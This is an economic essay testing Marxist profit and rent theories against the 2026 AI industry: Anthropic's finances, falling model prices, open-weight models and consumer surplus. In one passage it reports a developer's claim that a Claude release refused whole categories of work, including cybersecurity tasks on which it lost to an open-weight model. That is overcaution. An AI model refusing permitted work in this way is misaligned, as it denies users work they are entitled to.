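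Marx's law concerns the average rate of profit across a whole economy. American after-tax profits reached a record share of GDP in 2026, which doesn't refute the law because the rate of profit can fall while profits rise. If profits rise from 10 to 12 while the capital invested rises from 100 to 150, the rate falls from 10% to 8%. Testing the law would require the combined return on all the capital in chip factories, data centers and labs over several years. Marx's law would be a plausible explanation if that return fell while the data centers were fully used, but if it fell because they stood idle, ordinary overbuilding would explain it just as well.

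### Debt and the possibility of a bust

Roberts, one of the best-known defenders of Marx's law, regards falling profitability as the underlying cause of economic crises. He argues that technology companies are investing in AI far ahead of the profits it brings in, and that the boom could end in a crash. The damage could spread widely, because technology companies supplied a large part of the recent growth in American profits. A crash would not by itself confirm his theory, because economists who reject Marx's law also expect bad results when investors overpay for new technology, as they have many times.

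The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

One of Anthropic's deals illustrates what the Bank means. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to cover losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom could then lose a large customer and have to compensate the lenders at the same time. After selling the chips, it will still bear much of the risk that nobody can pay for them.

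Anthropic has had little trouble raising money so far. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from the company's plans that financing is unlikely to be the next obstacle to building more computing capacity. The successful share sale supports this conclusion. But investors' willingness to pay for data centers doesn't show that the data centers will earn enough.

The best case against a bust is that fast-growing companies often accept losses because they are investing. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and development. Computing for customers cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, so revenue from the models already on sale easily covered the computing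 they used. In the first nine months of the year, operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

The longer the results of research keep earning money, the more the research counts as investment. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion developing a model that then brings in $1 billion a month after the cost of running it. If rivals take a year to match it, the lab gains $6 billion. If they take four months, it loses $2 billion and has to start again. In the second case, the lab can't stop spending on research without losing its customers, so the research is closer to a running cost. Anthropic's growth suggests that its research has paid off so far, but commitments that run to 2045 are based on the assumption that this will continue for a long time.

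### Rentier, capitalist firm or channel?

Anthropic doesn't look like a rentier yet. Even by the fairer measure, its profit of $1.4 billion a quarter comes to about $5.7 billion a year, or 4% of the roughly $130 billion it has raised. Its customers can switch to competitors, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The company also organizes research and production, which a rentier in Vercellone's sense does not.

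Anthropic would eventually need annual profits of $150 billion, more than twice its current annual revenue, to give shareholders 10% a year on its $1.5 trillion valuation. Investors who paid that price must expect enormous growth, lasting protection from competitors, or both. Only profits that came from that protection would count as rent, and no such profits have appeared in the accounts.

Some of its shareholders fit Vercellone's description better. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares, held mostly by "strategic business partners". The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share with no claim on profits, and an independent trust chooses most of the board. A partner with nonvoting shares can therefore gain billions from the lab's rising value without directing its work. But partners that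 also supply computing power have a function in production, and they took a risk when they invested.

Anthropic passes most of its revenue on to suppliers, and OpenAI passed on even more in 2025. A supermarket also spends most of its takings on goods from other companies, but it doesn't promise its suppliers 13 years of revenue or raise $79 billion from shareholders while its largest bills are coming due. On the 2026 figures, Anthropic is an ordinary capitalist firm in an expensive competition, and its suppliers are collecting most of the money before anyone knows whether the lab will earn a lasting profit.

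## Falling prices and open-weight models

Anthropic will earn a lasting profit only if it can keep charging much more for its models than they cost to build and run. Vercellone thought the owners of knowledge could do this only by enforcing scarcity, because knowledge is cheap to copy. AI models are a good test of this argument because some developers keep their models secret while others let anyone download them.

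### The price of a given test score

For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of math, science and game playing. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent:

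0.30 / 0.0004 = 750

Epoch AI's own figure is 725. By either figure, the price drop in this example is unusually large. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, to roughly 0.6 cents.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed level of performance. It attributes about a threefold annual gain to more efficient algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition.

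A falling price is compatible with Vercellone's theory, because a monopolist also charges less when its costs fall. Suppose the only owner of a model earns most by charging twice what each answer costs to produce. If better chips and software cut that cost from 10 cents to 1 cent, the price drops from 20 cents to 2, but half of every payment is still rent. To test the theory, we need to know whether rent is shrinking as a share of the price.

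Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter just after the score is first reached, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They think this may be because companies briefly charge a premium until rivals catch up, which is how extra surplus value disappears in *Capital*. But the pattern would look much the same if engineers made the easiest savings first.

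### How spending can rise as prices fall

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. AI companies hope for a similar effect on their revenue. Whether they get it depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is constant:

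new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − elasticity)

If the price falls to a tenth, spending stays the same when the price elasticity of demand is 1, rises by 58% when it is 1.2, and falls by 37% when it is 0.8. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) notes that the elasticity for computing has been close to 1 for decades, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant.

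EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the average price per token for OpenRouter's customers fell by 83% between the first full week of January and mid-November 2026, while paid use rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold. But the price elasticity of demand dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, and in the latest four weeks use rose by 39% while spending didn't grow. These figures leave out subscriptions and the labs' direct sales, so they don't show that the industry's revenue has stopped growing.

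*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) illustrates an elasticity of 1 with a bank that has $2 million to spend on AI contract review. If the price falls to a tenth, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts for the same $2 million, and its head of operations has no good argument for a bigger budget.

The cost of checking AI's work may also explain why buyers respond less to price cuts than they did, since it reduces what they save on wages. If a task takes $2 of computing and $8 of checking, a 90% cut in the price of computing lowers the total from $10 to $8.20. Another 90% cut lowers it only to $8.02, which will persuade few new customers.

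Spending can also rise because buyers move to better models. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are larger and produce more text as they reason. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price paid per token stayed fairly steady even as models of any given ability got much cheaper.

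### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

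Other measures show longer lags. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, open-weight models were four months behind on average in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on public ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, so three months is probably too short an estimate for practical work. These comparisons can't include closed models that the labs haven't released.

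If every customer left as soon as an open-weight model caught up, a lab would have little time to recover the cost of its own model, even if the lag were longer. The leading labs' revenue is growing fast, which suggests that most customers stay longer or move to the same lab's next model.

### What it costs to run a free model

Once someone has copied a song or a chemical formula, using it costs almost nothing. Anyone can download an open-weight model cheaply too, but every answer it produces takes chips and electricity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that in July 2026, demand for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. The scarcity came from limited computing capacity, not from a patent or copyright.

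Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1,500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,500 / 80 ≈ 19

Just holding the model therefore takes 19 chips, which cost about $285,000 at $15,000 each. A hosting company can spread this cost over thousands of users, so renting will be much cheaper for most people.

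Many companies compete to host models. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for OpenRouter's customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. More than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. This competition should push the price of using an open model down toward the cost of computing. But that cost includes the chip makers' high margins, so users of open models may still be paying rent to the chip makers.

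### Temporary lead or enforced scarcity

For older models, the evidence clearly favors *Capital*, where competition removes an innovator's extra profit, over Vercellone, who expected property rights to preserve it. Demirer and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, the price of models as good as the best of 2023 had fallen to about a thousandth of its earlier level. They also found that the most used model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest market share at some point that year.

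The newest models are harder to judge. The prices below come from Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* and Willison's (2026) *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | Closed | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | Closed | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (October 2026) | Closed | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Open from November | $10 |

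Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus 5, but its lead was brief. By October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of Fable 5's successor at 53, and cost less than half as much per token as Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55. OpenAI charged the same for its closed Sol model as Moonshot did for the open Kimi, so keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee a high price. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the closed labs less than one might think, because those labs keep making each level of ability cheaper themselves.

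Vercellone's best support is a price difference that competition hasn't removed. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores, yet accounted for less than 30% of the tokens used. Dubach cites an estimate from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that open-weight models handle 19% of businesses' tokens but receive 4% of their spending. The other models' tokens must then cost more than five times as much on average:

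(96/81) / (4/19) ≈ 5.6

But nobody forbids these customers to switch. If they are paying for quality that the benchmarks don't capture, as the longer lag on private tests suggests, the premium is extra surplus value. If they stay because switching is expensive, some of the premium is closer to rent.

A price experiment in the summer of 2026 favors the first explanation. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted two models for less than three weeks, daily use rose 13.8-fold for one and 5.6-fold for the other. Most of the market share they gained came from other labs. Customers who switch that quickly aren't tied to a supplier, at least on a platform designed to make switching easy. A bank that has built a closed model into its own systems may find switching much harder.

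Some restrictions on access make AI scarcer, though not always to the owner's benefit. *The Kimi K3 Moment* (Bochinski 2026), a software developer's complaint about American policy, describes how the government delayed Fable and how the version Anthropic finally sold refused whole categories of work. Bochinski cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which the open-weight GLM 5.2 beat Claude at cybersecurity tasks, and he attributes the result to Claude's refusals. If he is right, the restriction helped a competitor. Anthropic also removed Fable from its $20 plan, but if the model cost too much to run at that price, as Bochinski believes, the scarcity was real rather than artificial.

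Secrecy could matter more if labs keep their strongest models for their own research. Competitors can't buy or imitate a model they can't access, and the lab that has it could use it to build its next model sooner. A public lag that grew year after year would be a sign of this, but the estimates so far range too widely to show a trend.

The evidence on prices matches *Capital*'s prediction better and counts against Vercellone's. Mainstream economists also expect competition to reduce an innovator's profits, so the evidence doesn't favor Marx's theory of value over theirs.

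### What consumers and business customers gain

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, when about 115 million adults used these tools:

$124.50 × 12 × 115 million ≈ $172 billion a year

This is an estimate of consumer surplus, the value people receive beyond what they pay. Most of it goes to a small number of users. The median was only $11.40, so half the respondents would have accepted that much or less. People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the total may be too high. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that by July 2026 the average value per user had fallen, although the number of users was still growing.

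Collis concluded that consumers received 93% of the gains from these tools in 2024, based on a consumer surplus of $97 billion and about $7 billion in American revenue. Their share has probably fallen since. The estimated surplus had grown by 77% by March 2026, while Anthropic's worldwide revenue alone reached an annual rate of $68 billion by the third quarter. Investors also funded some of the consumers' gain, since OpenAI spent far more in 2025 than it received from its customers.

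Relative surplus value would require the service to lower living costs enough to affect wages. This is unlikely, because half of its users value it at $11.40 a month or less.

It is harder to tell what business customers keep. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. AI may have done little for the rest, or competition may have passed their savings on to buyers. Suppose a translation agency charges $22 a page and AI cuts its costs from $20 to $15. Its profit rises from $2 a page to $7. Once its rivals have the same tools and the price drops to $17, its profit is $2 again and its clients get the whole saving. The agency might then truthfully tell McKinsey that AI had no effect on its profit.

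Some software companies have raised prices while tokens got cheaper. The blogger stevenc81 cites a December 2025 report by the procurement firm Tropic, which found that sellers of business software asked for 20% to 37% more when customers renewed contracts for products with AI features. After negotiation, prices rose about 12%. This fits Vercellone better than the market for models does, because a company that keeps its records in one supplier's software can't easily leave.

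### Open weights and common ownership

Dean Ball of OpenAI warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", Krywko reports. OpenAI competes with those models, and the comparison to communism is exaggerated. But publishing the weights removes one kind of exclusion, because anyone with the hardware can run or modify the model and the developer can't recall the copies. Some of what the model learned from public writing also returns to the public, though the writers aren't paid.

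James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that "open weight" is not the same as "open source". A developer can publish a model's parameters without disclosing the training data or how it built the model, which makes it hard for others to check the model or build a similar one.

Common ownership in Marx's sense would also cover the means of production, including the computers. A university or a large trade union could afford 19 chips to run a published model, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. But training a new leading model takes far more computing power, so a few companies decide what it can do and whether to publish it.

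Those companies have commercial reasons to publish. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that American export controls limit how many chips Chinese labs can get, and that open weights let Moonshot's model spread by running on other companies' hardware while Moonshot still sells access itself. OpenAI and Google publish some models but keep their best ones closed. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before it published the weights, and it could keep a later model closed if that were more profitable.
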